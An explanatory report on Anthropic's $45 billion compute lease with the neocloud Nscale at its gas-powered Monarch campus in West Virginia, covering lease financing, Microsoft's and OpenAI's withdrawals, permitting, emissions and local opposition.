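# Anthropic's $45 billion computing deal with Nscale

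## What a compute lease is, and how Nscale came to sell them

A compute lease is a contract under which one company rents installed, running AI chips from another for several years. In August 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, signed such a lease with Nscale, a two-year-old London company. Anthropic will pay about $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts of capacity, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. The chips will be housed in West Virginia, in the first building of Nscale's Monarch Compute Campus, which is due to open in late 2027.

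Anthropic sells access to Claude, charging individuals by subscription and businesses mostly by how much text the model reads and writes. It needs computing power to train each new model, which ties up a great many chips for months, and to run the finished model whenever a customer sends a request. As it gains customers, it needs more chips. The company is also preparing to list on the stock market, where investors will want to know how much it has promised to pay for those chips.

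### Renting chips instead of buying them

Models like Claude run on chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once. Nscale buys most of its GPUs from the American company Nvidia. A developer that wanted to own its GPUs would also have to find land, wait for a grid connection and build a data center with heavy cooling, and pay for all this before the first chip ran. *Built to scale*, by the Australian law firm Allens, puts the cost of building a 100-megawatt AI data center at A$1.5–2.0 billion, and adds that grid connections and substations often need funding years before the site is fully let. Renting spreads the cost over the life of the lease, and the supplier bears the risk that the chips will be worth less than expected when it ends. In return, the developer pays the supplier a margin and depends on it to finish the data center on time.

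Some suppliers are landlords that rent out a building with power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own chips. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out large clusters of AI chips. Nscale (2025) lists computing, networking, storage and managed software, which it provides in data centers it owns or in space it rents in other firms' buildings. It also maintains the machines. A single project can involve both kinds of supplier. Nscale (2025) announced a Texas project in which Ionic Digital leases a site to Nscale, which fills it with GPUs and rents them to Microsoft. A megawatt from a neocloud costs far more than one from a landlord because the price includes the chips.

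The industry sells data center capacity in megawatts. These measure the power a site can supply, so two sites with the same capacity can do different amounts of computing if one has newer chips. Nscale puts the capacity of its Texas campus, which is to hold 104,000 GPUs, at about 240 megawatts, or about 2.3 kilowatts for each GPU and the equipment around it. Some sellers count only the power that reaches the computing equipment, while others count everything the site draws, including cooling, so their figures may not be comparable.

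The usual unit for comparing rental prices is the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. If every GPU on the Texas campus ran nonstop for a year, Microsoft would get about 911 million GPU-hours.

### How a signed contract pays for the chips

A young neocloud rarely has the money for the chips it has promised to deliver, so once a customer signs, it borrows against the contract from banks or private lenders. It spends the loan, and some of its shareholders' money, on the building and the chips. The customer starts paying after it has checked and accepted the finished capacity. The rent covers running costs and repays the loan, and the shareholders keep what is left. When Nscale signed its first large contract with Microsoft, its Norwegian partner Aker (2025) told the Oslo stock exchange that cash flow from the contract would help fund the project's construction.

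Lenders accept the arrangement largely because such contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer promises to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it. A company that leases 100 megawatts but needs only 60 still pays for 100.

A neocloud's profit margin can be thin, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a neocloud spends $10 billion on a site and its chips, and borrows $8 billion of that at 9 percent over six years. It owes the lender about $1.78 billion a year. If the customer pays $2.5 billion a year and the site costs $400 million a year to run, about $320 million a year remains for the shareholders. If the building opens a year late, the neocloud collects no rent that year but owes $720 million in interest alone, which is more than two years of the expected surplus.

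This is why the delivery date matters so much to lenders. Under one of Nscale's agreements with Anthropic, the service term for each portion of the capacity starts only when Anthropic accepts it, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). Allens judges that long construction times and delivery risk make data centers riskier than traditional infrastructure, even when customer contracts of 10 to 15 years or longer make the revenue look stable. Nscale's first large Microsoft contract runs for five years and Anthropic's for six, which leaves less time to recover from a bad start.

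The customer's credit matters just as much, because the customer's payments repay the loan. Nscale lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026, so a bank that lends against one of its Microsoft contracts is relying mainly on Microsoft. Sometimes a stronger company also backs the neocloud itself. 李 reports in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO* that Nvidia, a supplier to Nscale and a shareholder in it, supports about $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations. The neocloud business depends on few customers. Microsoft accounted for about 67 percent of the 2025 revenue of CoreWeave, a larger neocloud, according to the same article.

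Nscale needs the contract to get the loan, and keeping the contract can also depend on the loan. 证券时报's *英伟达投的AI算力公司，冲刺美股IPO* reports that some of Nscale's large customer contracts require it to raise the construction money first, and that customers may be able to end them if it falls short.

Announcements in this business range from firm commitments to hopes. A letter of intent is a signed statement that two parties plan to make a contract, but it normally does not bind them to the main terms. Microsoft signed one for Monarch in March 2026 and dropped the plan that summer.

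Total contract value is the sum of all payments expected over the life of signed contracts, so a six-year lease at $2 billion a year adds $12 billion on the day it is signed. The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* pointed out that the first chip may still be years from running at that point. Nscale calls the part already in service "active" and the rest "contracted". At the end of August 2026, it reported a total contract value of $103.4 billion, of which $2.6 billion was active.

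Those two figures come from Nscale's prospectus (Form S-1), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Nscale filed a preliminary version on September 18, 2026, with the number of shares and the price still blank (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). American law makes a company liable for false statements in a prospectus, so it deserves more trust than a press release.

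### From bitcoin mining to Microsoft

Nscale grew out of Arkon Energy, a bitcoin mining company from Melbourne. Josh Payne, who had once worked in coal mining, founded Arkon with Nathan Townsend. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers day and night to earn new coins, and they go where electricity is cheap. Arkon had sites in Ohio and Norway. When demand for AI took off, companies could earn far more per megawatt by running AI chips than by mining bitcoin. The Next Web explains that miners already had large power connections and knew how to run dense computing sites, and several of them switched to AI computing.

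Arkon's own change was untidy. In December 2023 Payne announced that it had raised $110 million, partly to expand its mining sites in the United States and partly to start an AI cloud service in Norway. Two months later Arkon tried to reach the Amsterdam stock exchange by merging with a shell company, and the two sides gave up the attempt in November 2024. By then the AI business had left. Nscale became a registered British company on May 29, 2024, with Payne as chief executive, according to Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained*. (Parent and offspring have since met again: a reorganization in May 2026 put Arkon and Nscale's older holding company under one new parent, Nscale Limited.)

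The new company began by renting out GPUs from AMD, a rival of Nvidia (Data Center Dynamics, *GPU cloud firm Nscale launches offering access to AMD GPUs*). Its main data center, at Glomfjord in Norway, ran on hydroelectric power. Nscale raised $155 million in December 2024. A month later the British government, which wanted national champions in AI, described it as "one of the UK's leading AI companies". Nscale was then about eight months old and had not yet had to file any accounts. Computer Weekly questioned the description because most of the directors lived in the United States and most of the working equipment was in Norway.

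Microsoft turned this small company into a large one, at least on paper. On September 17, 2025, Nscale, Microsoft and Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company, signed a binding five-year contract worth about $6.2 billion for GPUs at Narvik, in northern Norway. Aker and Nscale were each to own half of the site. Eight days later, Nscale announced that it had raised $1.1 billion in a round led by Aker. Aker put in $285 million, partly in cash and partly in land at Narvik, and received 9.3 percent of Nscale (Aker, 2025). Other investors included Nvidia, Dell and Nokia. A further round in October brought the total above $1.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Is Said to Eye $2 Billion Funding Round* (2026).

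In October 2025 Nscale also announced a much wider agreement with Microsoft. The plan at that time was for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs in four countries.

| Site | GPUs for Microsoft | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, United States | about 104,000 | from the third quarter of 2026 |
| Narvik, Norway | about 52,000 | in stages from 2026 |
| Loughton, England | about 23,000 | from the first quarter of 2027 |
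| Sines, Portugal | about 12,600 | from the first quarter of 2026 |

European Business Magazine's *Nscale Strikes $14 Billion Microsoft Deal as It Pushes Toward an IPO* estimated the Microsoft contract at up to $14 billion, while SiliconANGLE's *Nscale inks 200,000-GPU data center contract with Microsoft* (2025) estimated it at up to $24 billion. The lower figure seems to cover only the Texas and Portugal sites and the higher one all four, which would explain most of the gap.

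In its October announcement, Nscale wrote that Microsoft held an option on a second phase of 700 megawatts in Texas, starting in late 2027. On November 5, 2026, more than a year later and with its prospectus already public, Nscale called that statement incorrect and removed it from the page. The site could still grow to 700 megawatts.

At the end of 2025, Nscale counted $38 billion in total contract value, of which $500 million was active. Its revenue for the year was $33 million. European Business Magazine wrote in October that the company had announced many new data centers but had not yet completed one from scratch. In January 2026 Nscale was in talks to raise about $2 billion more, and it closed that round in March, when it also bought the Monarch site.

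### How OpenAI left and who took its place

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a competitor of Anthropic, had put its Stargate brand on two Nscale projects in 2025. Stargate is OpenAI's program for expanding its data center capacity. Stargate Norway, announced in July, was a 230-megawatt site at Narvik, on the campus where Microsoft became a customer in September. Stargate UK, also announced in September, was to use several British sites.

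Others soon treated OpenAI as a settled customer. Aker named OpenAI and Microsoft as the first two customers at Narvik, and Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) called OpenAI an anchor customer. OpenAI was more careful. Its *Introducing Stargate Norway* says the company "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", meaning a buyer who commits to take what a project produces. OpenAI promised even less for Britain, where *Introducing Stargate UK* says it will "explore" taking up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later.

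On April 9, 2026, OpenAI paused the British project, saying it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Within a week, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that Microsoft had agreed to rent 30,000 more GPUs at Narvik, in Norway, from Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation. OpenAI had discussed taking about half of the site's 230 megawatts but had never reached an agreement.

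It is less clear who replaced OpenAI in Britain. Google reportedly agreed to rent Nvidia GPUs from Nscale in West London, and several accounts, including The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*, present it as the successor. But *Google Secures Capacity at Nscale Facility in West London* (Oladimeji, 2026) says this data center is separate from those OpenAI was expected to use, so Google may not have taken over the capacity meant for OpenAI.

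李 cites OpenAI's exit as evidence that long-term contracts can fall through, but in Norway OpenAI had no contract to break. Its exit there shows instead that a customer can appear in press releases for nine months, and in a partner's notice to the stock exchange, without owing anything. Microsoft's binding contract at Narvik stayed in force and grew.

OpenAI may still use the chips at Narvik. It now plans to rent capacity there through Microsoft, which it considers cheaper, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*. Nscale's lenders probably prefer this arrangement, since Microsoft will pay the rent even if OpenAI's plans change.

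## March 2026: Nscale buys the West Virginia site and Microsoft signs a letter of intent

Over eight days in March 2026, Nscale raised $2 billion, agreed to buy a site in West Virginia and found a prospective tenant for it.

On March 9, before either deal, Nscale (2026) announced a $2 billion funding round that valued the company at $14.6 billion. Aker and 8090 Industries, an American investment firm, led the round. Nvidia, Dell, Nokia and Lenovo took part, as did financial firms such as Citadel and Jane Street. Not all of the $2 billion was new money, because it included an earlier advance that converted into shares. Aker contributed $350 million in cash and its half of the Narvik joint venture. Aker reported that this contribution and the settlement of an older agreement raised its stake in Nscale from 9.3 percent to about 23.9 percent. Sheryl Sandberg, a former chief operating officer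 of Meta; Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who later worked for Meta; and Susan Decker, a former president of Yahoo, joined the board.

The Information, a technology news site, reported on documents that Goldman Sachs had prepared for the fundraising, in which Nscale forecast revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027, assuming it completed the West Virginia purchase. The 2027 forecast is hard to believe because Nscale's signed contracts at the end of 2025 were worth a total of $38 billion over their full terms, and the West Virginia site was not due to deliver its first chips until late 2027.

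On March 16, Nscale agreed to buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp), the developer of the Monarch Compute Campus on the Ohio River in Mason County. AIPCorp held "rights to acquire" 2,250 acres, according to Aker's *Nscale to acquire American Intelligence & Power Corporation* (2026), so the purchase did not by itself give Nscale ownership of all the land. Nscale paid in cash and shares and did not publish the price. Aker expected the new shares to reduce its stake in Nscale from 23.9 to 22.7 percent. If they account for the whole reduction, the sellers received about 5 percent of the enlarged company, worth roughly $750 million at the March valuation, plus an unknown amount of cash.

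8090 Industries was on both sides of this purchase. It had just co-led Nscale's funding round, and it had founded AIPCorp with Fidelis New Energy, a Houston developer, seven weeks earlier. Fidelis had worked on the project since 2021 and first announced it in August 2023 as a 1-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) data center running on hydrogen, with a hydrogen plant next door, according to *Monarch Compute Campus*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview. Fidelis and 8090 relaunched it in January 2026 with a planned size of 8 gigawatts, running on natural gas. AIPCorp's chief executive, Daniel Shapiro, moved to Nscale with the staff of both companies and became its head of power.

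### What Microsoft signed

Nscale announced its letter of intent with Microsoft at the same time as the purchase. The letter covered up to 1.35 gigawatts of computing capacity and about 430,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, more than twice as many as Microsoft had agreed to rent in all four countries the previous October. Deliveries would start in late 2027, in several stages.

Nscale (2026) described a plan in which Microsoft would buy computing services for several years, as it does at Narvik, and also take a long lease on the data center itself. The companies did not publish the length or price of either agreement, or explain how the two would fit together. Chips lose most of their value within several years, while a building can last for decades, so Microsoft may have planned to rent Nscale's chips at first and keep leasing the building afterward, perhaps with chips of its own. A long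 lease would also have helped Nscale borrow, because repaying the loans for the building and the power plant would not have depended on finding a new tenant after five or six years.

Nscale was to build, own and operate the gas plant, the buildings and the GPUs. "Microsoft owns nothing," Measured AI wrote in *Microsoft's Monarch Option*. Microsoft also had no obligations under the letter, and it withdrew that summer. In the meantime, others treated it as the customer, much as they had treated OpenAI at Narvik. Cleanview listed Microsoft as the site's end customer, and environmental groups calculated how the site would affect Microsoft's emissions.

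### The Vera Rubin rack and its power

Vera Rubin is Nvidia's 2026 generation of AI hardware. Nvidia sells it as a complete liquid-cooled rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera central processors. The central processors prepare the work and feed it to the GPUs.

The number 72 is how many GPUs share one very fast internal network. A large AI model does not fit in a single GPU's memory, so engineers split it across many GPUs, which must exchange intermediate results at every step of a calculation. GPUs in the same rack can do this fast enough to work almost like one large processor. Traffic between racks is slower, so engineers try to keep the heaviest exchanges inside a rack.

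Microsoft's 430,000 GPUs would have filled about 5,970 racks. Dividing 1.35 gigawatts by 430,000 gives about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, or about 226 kilowatts per rack, enough for well over 150 average American homes. If the 1.35 gigawatts cover the whole site, those figures include power for cooling and other equipment.

The 1.35 gigawatts probably include the power for cooling, though Nscale has not been clear about it. Shapiro explained that the data center would use about 1.35 gigawatts and that cooling takes about 30 percent of a data center's electricity (Ross, 2026, *Construction 'weeks away,' Mason County data center operational in early 2027*). That would leave about 945 megawatts for the computing equipment, or 2.2 kilowatts per GPU. But Nscale also called the 1.35 gigawatts "AI compute capacity", which could mean the power that reaches the chips. This reading is less likely, because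 the site would then draw about 1.9 gigawatts with cooling, close to the full output of the planned power plant, and few engines would be left in reserve.

The result is about a third higher than the 2.3 kilowatts per GPU at Nscale's Texas campus, which is due to use Nvidia's previous generation of chips. Newer chips generally draw more power but do more computing per watt, so a megawatt at Monarch should provide more computing than a megawatt in Texas, even though it powers fewer GPUs.

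Nscale planned three buildings for this first phase. An even split of the 1.35 gigawatts would give each building 450 megawatts, close to the 460 megawatts that Anthropic later rented in the first one. If each GPU uses 3.1 kilowatts, 460 megawatts would power about 147,000 GPUs in roughly 2,000 racks.

### A power plant made of a thousand engines

The developer of a data center this size would normally ask a utility for a grid connection. The utility then studies whether its lines and power stations can carry the extra load, and builds whatever is missing. This can take years, according to The Next Web's *Nscale signs 1.35GW Microsoft LOI for a West Virginia AI campus* (2026). Nscale chose to forgo a connection and plans to generate all of Monarch's electricity on site from gas. It argues that this also protects other customers in the state, who would not have to pay for new lines or compete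 with the data center for power.

Developers that generate their own electricity can also face delays, because the large turbines that usually drive gas power stations have wait lists of several years, according to The Information. Nscale plans to link about 1,000 much smaller generators from Caterpillar, the American machinery maker, which can supply them sooner. These are piston engines, similar in principle to a truck's. AIPCorp ordered 2 gigawatts of them in January 2026, before Nscale bought it. Caterpillar was to deliver them between September 2026 and August 2027, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Utility Scale Microgrid Coming To Mason County*.

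Ross's *Point Pleasant data center* summarizes an air permit application that describes the layout. Each of the three H-shaped buildings has four wings, and each wing gets its own group of 72 generators, for a total of 864. Each generator supplies 2.5 megawatts, so together they can produce 2.16 gigawatts. The engines are more powerful than those in the largest towboats on that stretch of the Ohio River. Nscale also wants 120 other engines, most of them diesel, for emergency power, fire pumps and similar uses.

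If the site uses 1.35 gigawatts, 540 of the 864 generators could supply it at full output. The other 324 are a reserve for repairs and breakdowns, which the site needs because it is off-grid and cannot draw power from elsewhere. Monarch will also have batteries, because demand can change sharply and almost at once when thousands of GPUs start or finish a calculation together, which is hard for a small power system to handle. The engines need about seven seconds to go from zero to full output, according to Cleanview, and batteries can respond faster.

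Nscale aimed to have 2 gigawatts of generation running by the first half of 2028. In his April interview with Ross, Shapiro said he expected construction to finish by the end of 2026 and about 2 gigawatts of generation early in 2027. But under the project's own schedule, Caterpillar's deliveries were to run until August 2027, so the full 2 gigawatts could not have been running early that year.

The plan for 8 gigawatts, the figure in most descriptions of Monarch, is much less definite. Nscale (2026) gave 2031 as the date for reaching about 8 gigawatts, but a few weeks later Shapiro had no timeline for the second phase. In January, Marcellus Drilling News' *Huge New Data Center Coming to Mason County, WV* had put the eventual size at 10 gigawatts.

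| Power | What it refers to | Position by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 gigawatts | computing capacity for Microsoft | letter of intent, since dropped |
| 2 gigawatts | Caterpillar generators | ordered, with deliveries to start in September |
| 2.16 gigawatts | main engines in the air permit application | under state review |
| 8 gigawatts | the full site, planned for 2031 | no generators ordered beyond the first 2 gigawatts |

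West Virginia's power stations have a combined capacity of about 16 gigawatts, so the full 8-gigawatt site would equal half of that. The Information put the cost of Nvidia-powered servers at more than $50 billion per gigawatt, or about $400 billion for the full site. Nscale was then worth $14.6 billion. Kelly Allen, who runs the nonprofit West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy, has warned that announcements of this kind usually quote the largest possible version of a project. Allen called the odds that a project happens at all "a coin flip" and thought the full version was even less likely.

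### What the state certified

A microgrid is a small electrical network with its own generators that can run apart from the public grid. West Virginia allows microgrids in special districts. An earlier state law required these districts to use renewable energy, and Fidelis obtained a district designation as part of its hydrogen project, according to CommercialSearch's *Nscale to Buy AIPCorp, Take Over 8 GW Megaproject*. In 2025 the legislature passed House Bill 2014, which opened the districts to other energy sources, including gas. Governor Patrick Morrisey signed it in Point Pleasant, the town nearest the site.

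Nscale calls Monarch the first state-certified AI microgrid in the United States. The certification legally allows the owner to generate power and sell it to data centers and other industrial customers. AIPCorp's *American Intelligence & Power Corporation Signs Agreement to be Acquired by Nscale* (2026) describes the microgrid as "non-jurisdictional", presumably because the state's utility regulator does not set its prices. Certification does not mean that the state has tested the design or approved the emissions, and Nscale still needs ordinary environmental permits.

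House Bill 2014 also bars local governments from applying their own zoning or noise rules to these projects and leaves them only 30 percent of the tax revenue, with the rest going to the state, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *As Data Centers Eye W.Va., Local Communities Feel Overlooked*. Chris Morris, who directs the state's Data Economy Office, says a single set of rules helps West Virginia compete with other states, and he points to a liaison whose job is to hear local concerns. The state's Democrats have promised to prioritize restoring local control. They hold less than a tenth of the seats in the legislature, but some Republicans also want to reform the law.

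### Gas, air, water and carbon

The gas would come from the Marcellus Shale, one of the largest gas fields in the United States, through more than one pipeline. The utility Hope Gas has announced plans to build one of them, the 30-mile Prosperity Line. In June 2026 the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection was still reviewing a construction permit for the pipelines to the site, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *WV DEP Reviews Gas Pipe Permits for Data Center in Mason County* (2026). A late pipeline would be a serious problem for Nscale, since the site is off-grid and has no other source of power.

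The engines also need an air permit, which an Nscale subsidiary applied for on April 20. Morgan King of the West Virginia Citizen Action Group, an advocacy organization, told Ross that WVDEP first decides whether the application is complete, then has 90 days to decide whether to issue a draft permit. The public has 30 days to comment on any draft, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency also has a part in the process. King had "grave concerns" about air pollution and its effect on public health, and called the project "certainly not a done deal." Shapiro responded to such worries by saying the plant would use the best available emission controls. WVDEP's *NSR Permit Applications* still listed the project among current applications in late November 2026. That month the Sierra Club, a national environmental group, named the site as a likely major source of pollution, according to West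 Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Sierra Club Lists Mason County Data Center As Potential Top Polluter* (2026).

Two estimates of the site's effect on the climate appeared within days of Microsoft's letter. Michael Thomas, the head of Cleanview, calculated that it could raise the emissions of Microsoft's data centers by 40 percent, according to KUOW's *Could Microsoft's off-grid data center project undermine climate goals?*. *Microsoft's annual pollution to skyrocket 44% from single off-grid gas-powered project* (2026), by the environmental group Stand.earth, put the increase at 44 percent of the whole company's annual emissions. Stand.earth built on Thomas's method, so the estimates are not independent. They remain relevant after Microsoft's withdrawal because the engines would emit about as much for any other tenant with the same load.

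Microsoft was still defending the project in July, when its sustainability chief, Melanie Nakagawa, was asked about its gas-powered sites in Texas and West Virginia. She said the company had to balance its climate goals against reliability and the need to get power soon. A spokesperson said Microsoft was looking at ways to reduce the effect of the emissions, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026).

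Nscale has promised to pursue carbon storage, which means capturing carbon dioxide and pumping it deep underground. It says it has "access to significant sequestration capacity" in West Virginia. In its March announcement, Nscale gave no date or amount and did not say who would build the capture equipment, without which the storage capacity is of little use. An affiliate of Fidelis won a state air permit for a carbon-capture plant in the county, but that plant would burn biomass, according to Tony in *DEP OKs data center-linked Mason County biomass site permit despite heavy opposition*. Cleanview observed that the January relaunch of Monarch had left out carbon storage.

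Nscale said that even at 8 gigawatts the campus would have no impact on the municipal water supply, but The Next Web pointed out that the company had not substantiated this. The statement may be true, but it does not cover the Ohio River, which Cleanview expects to supply the cooling water. Shapiro described the cooling as a closed loop, which recirculates the same water, with minimal impact on water resources. A closed loop does use much less water than evaporative cooling, but the company has not published how much it would take from the river.

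### The neighbors

Residents first organized over an error in the deadline for public comment on a stormwater permit, which Monarch's developers needed before they could start moving earth. Comments were due March 15, but WVDEP's email list gave the date as March 25. Douglas (2026) reported that more than 60 people came to a meeting about the project on March 17, two days after the deadline. Some of them then formed a protest group, Protect Mason County WV. The department agreed to read comments that arrived by March 25, according to WV Citizen Action Group's *After Clerical Error, DEP Agrees to Later Deadline for Comments* (2026).

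At a meeting in April, Nscale gave $250,000 to the sheriff's department, $150,000 to the ambulance service and $50,000 to the county's economic development authority. "We want to make sure we're supporting before we show up," Shapiro told Ross. Shapiro also promised 700 jobs on the site. The mayor of Point Pleasant, Amber Tatterson, acknowledged the opposition and hoped that the project would turn out to be "what we're being told." Jonathan Pinson, a state legislator who lives about four miles away, called the residents' concerns legitimate.

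Noise was one of the main worries. Shapiro argued that the notoriously loud data centers were 10 to 15 years old and that noise-control methods had improved since. He said Monarch would use insulated buildings, noise-reduction equipment like that in hospitals, and earth banks and trees to block the remaining noise. No one can check this until the engines run, and if the site is too loud, the county cannot enforce a noise limit of its own.

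Earthworks caused the damage in the first months. Randy and Marsha Frame, who live next to the site, told West Virginia Public Broadcasting that runoff flooded their yard in May and that heavy machinery had shaken their house enough to damage its foundation. On July 11 heavy rain overwhelmed the barriers along the southern edge of the site, and muddy water ran into the neighborhood. WVDEP issued an enforcement order three days later (WVDEP, 2026). Inspectors had also found that crews elsewhere on the site had started work before installing the required sediment controls, and the department stopped work there until the controls were in place. The company told WVDEP that it would clean up and repair the affected homes at its own expense.

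Kevin Queen, another neighbor, said local politicians had relied on the data center companies' own revenue forecasts and had been deceived. The Frames want to stay, but 60 percent of the homeowners in their neighborhood had agreed to sell to the developers before the first building went up.

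## Summer 2026: Microsoft withdraws and Anthropic signs

On August 26, 2026, Bloomberg News reported that Anthropic would rent the first building at Monarch and that Microsoft had withdrawn earlier in the summer, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale's $45bn AI compute contract*. The report made public the end of Microsoft and Nscale's plan for Monarch, which neither company had announced.

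The exact date of Microsoft's exit is unclear. Its sustainability chief was still defending the project in July, and on August 17 Measured AI published a long analysis that treated Microsoft as the main tenant. A contract as large as Anthropic's usually takes weeks or months to negotiate, so Nscale was probably in talks with Anthropic by then. The news spread slowly, and in early September The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* still described Microsoft's letter of intent as if it were in force.

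### Why Microsoft could leave without a penalty

The letter of intent did not oblige Microsoft to rent anything, so Microsoft owed Nscale no rent when it withdrew. Such letters usually bind the parties only on secondary matters, such as keeping the talks confidential. The companies never published the letter, but Forkast and Measured AI both describe it as non-binding.

Measured AI compared the letter to an option that let Microsoft take the capacity if it still wanted it, while Nscale and its lenders carried the construction risk. The comparison is loose, because the buyer of an option normally pays for it and the seller must in return honor an agreed price. There is no sign that Microsoft paid for the letter, and if it was non-binding, Nscale was also free to ask for more money or choose another tenant.

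But Nscale had far more to lose, because it was planning to invest more than $20 billion in the campus and its power plant, not counting the chips. Site work began in April, when no customer was obliged to use the campus.

Microsoft had left itself room to withdraw. When the companies announced the letter in March, Jon Tinter, Microsoft's president of business development, called the collaboration "an important step". He also said that Microsoft based its data center plans on near-term and long-term demand, according to Nscale.

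### Why Microsoft and Google did not take the capacity

Most of what is known about why Microsoft withdrew comes from one unnamed person, whose account the news site Semafor published two days after the Anthropic news (Capelouto, 2026, *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal*). According to this person, Microsoft left while reviewing its data center portfolio and its share of on-site power generation. Google had also been in talks to rent capacity at Monarch, but these failed for reasons related to an internal review of its computing needs and capital spending. Microsoft declined to comment, and Google did not respond.

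A week later, TNW's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026) reported that Microsoft and Google had both "passed on" the $45 billion deal. That goes further than Capelouto's report, because Microsoft had been considering all three buildings and Anthropic's contract covers only one. Capelouto did not say how much capacity Google discussed, at what price, or whether its talks came before or after Microsoft's exit. It is also unclear who the source works for, and someone close to Nscale would have a motive to blame the customers' internal reviews rather than the site.

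One possible explanation is that richer companies examined Monarch and found it too risky or too expensive. Measured AI wrote that Amazon, Meta and the neocloud Fluidstack had reportedly looked at the site before Nscale bought it, and that none made a deal. Including Microsoft and Google, five companies considered Monarch and did not sign a contract.

In early August 2026, little more than a year before the planned opening, Cleanview found that work on the data center buildings and the power plant had not begun. The state had not issued the air permit for the engines. Nscale had never completed a data center from scratch, and this one would have no grid connection as backup.

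Planning documents put the cost of the three-building campus and its power plant at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips, according to The Next Web. Nscale would have to recover most of that from its tenants. The price it discussed with Microsoft is not public, but at the rate Anthropic agreed to pay, 1.35 gigawatts would cost Microsoft about $132 billion over six years. Microsoft had already committed about $46 billion to Nscale at other sites, by Measured AI's count.

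Construction risk is a weaker explanation than cost for Microsoft's withdrawal. A late opening would have disrupted Microsoft's plans, but most of the financial loss would have fallen on Nscale and its lenders. Anthropic would likewise lose mainly time if the building were late, so its signature does not prove that the construction risk is low.

The earlier visitors are also weak evidence. Large technology companies look at many more sites than they use, and their reasons for turning this one down are unknown. Before March, the developer was also offering them a different product, a site with its own power supply but without Nscale's installed chips.

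The other explanation is that Microsoft and Google needed the capacity less than Anthropic did. On an earnings call in July, Google's executives said that computing supply was limited and that developing frontier AI came first. Google does that work on its own custom infrastructure, according to Capelouto, so Nvidia GPUs in West Virginia would have helped it little. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had also just reported negative free cash flow, meaning that it invested more than its business brought in. That gave Google reason to be selective, although money was still available and Alphabet was raising its spending forecast.

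Microsoft had previously given up capacity that other companies wanted. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen said Microsoft had scrapped leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" with at least two data center operators. A month later, they found that Google was taking over some of the capacity Microsoft had given up abroad, and Meta some of it in the United States, according to Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*. Microsoft said it was on track to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that fiscal year.

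Anthropic, by contrast, was short of computing power, which gave it a strong reason to accept a site with drawbacks. Earlier in 2026, growing demand had led it to tighten usage limits on some Claude services. It then rented more than 300 megawatts from SpaceX and said this would let it raise the limits again, according to Data Centre Review. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said his company had enough computing power to keep its coding tool, Codex, available.

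The on-site power generation in Capelouto's account fits both explanations, because Monarch's gas plant is a feature of the site but how much it matters depends on the tenant. Microsoft was already facing questions about another gas-powered site, in Texas, and it has pledged to become carbon negative, removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. Measured AI calculates from permit documents that Monarch's plant could emit up to 11 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Nscale would own the plant, so Microsoft could report these emissions as its supplier's, but the pledge covers suppliers' emissions too.

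Microsoft therefore seems more likely to have withdrawn because the site didn't suit its plans than because any careful company would have rejected it. This conclusion is tentative because it relies heavily on one anonymous account.

In October 2026, Microsoft confirmed that it had pulled out of a second Nscale project, a data center in Britain, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Nscale had planned to install about 23,000 GPUs for Microsoft at the site, in Loughton. Two exits within months do not necessarily mean that Microsoft was losing confidence in Nscale. Loughton reportedly could not get enough power until the 2030s, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026), a problem that Monarch does not share. Microsoft had also agreed to rent 30,000 more GPUs at Narvik as recently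 as April.

### The news of August 26

People familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that Anthropic would pay about $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts in the first of Monarch's three buildings, according to Verdict. Nscale would install Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips there, and they would start running in late 2027.

Reuters at first relayed Bloomberg's report, in Babu (2026), *Anthropic to pay Nscale $45 billion to rent AI computing power*, and later cited a person familiar with the matter who named Anthropic as the customer. CNBC spoke to two people with knowledge of the deal, who asked to remain anonymous because the details were confidential, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic and Nscale strike $45 billion cloud deal*. The three news organizations may have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports are not necessarily independent.

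Aker, the Norwegian investor that owned about a quarter of Nscale, was the only company to disclose any of this publicly. In a regulatory notice that evening, Aker (2026) announced that Nscale had signed a contract worth about $45 billion in total with "an undisclosed customer" for AI computing capacity at Monarch. Aker trades on the Oslo stock exchange, where companies must publish news likely to move their share price. Nscale was its second-largest holding, and Aker's shares rose on the news, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

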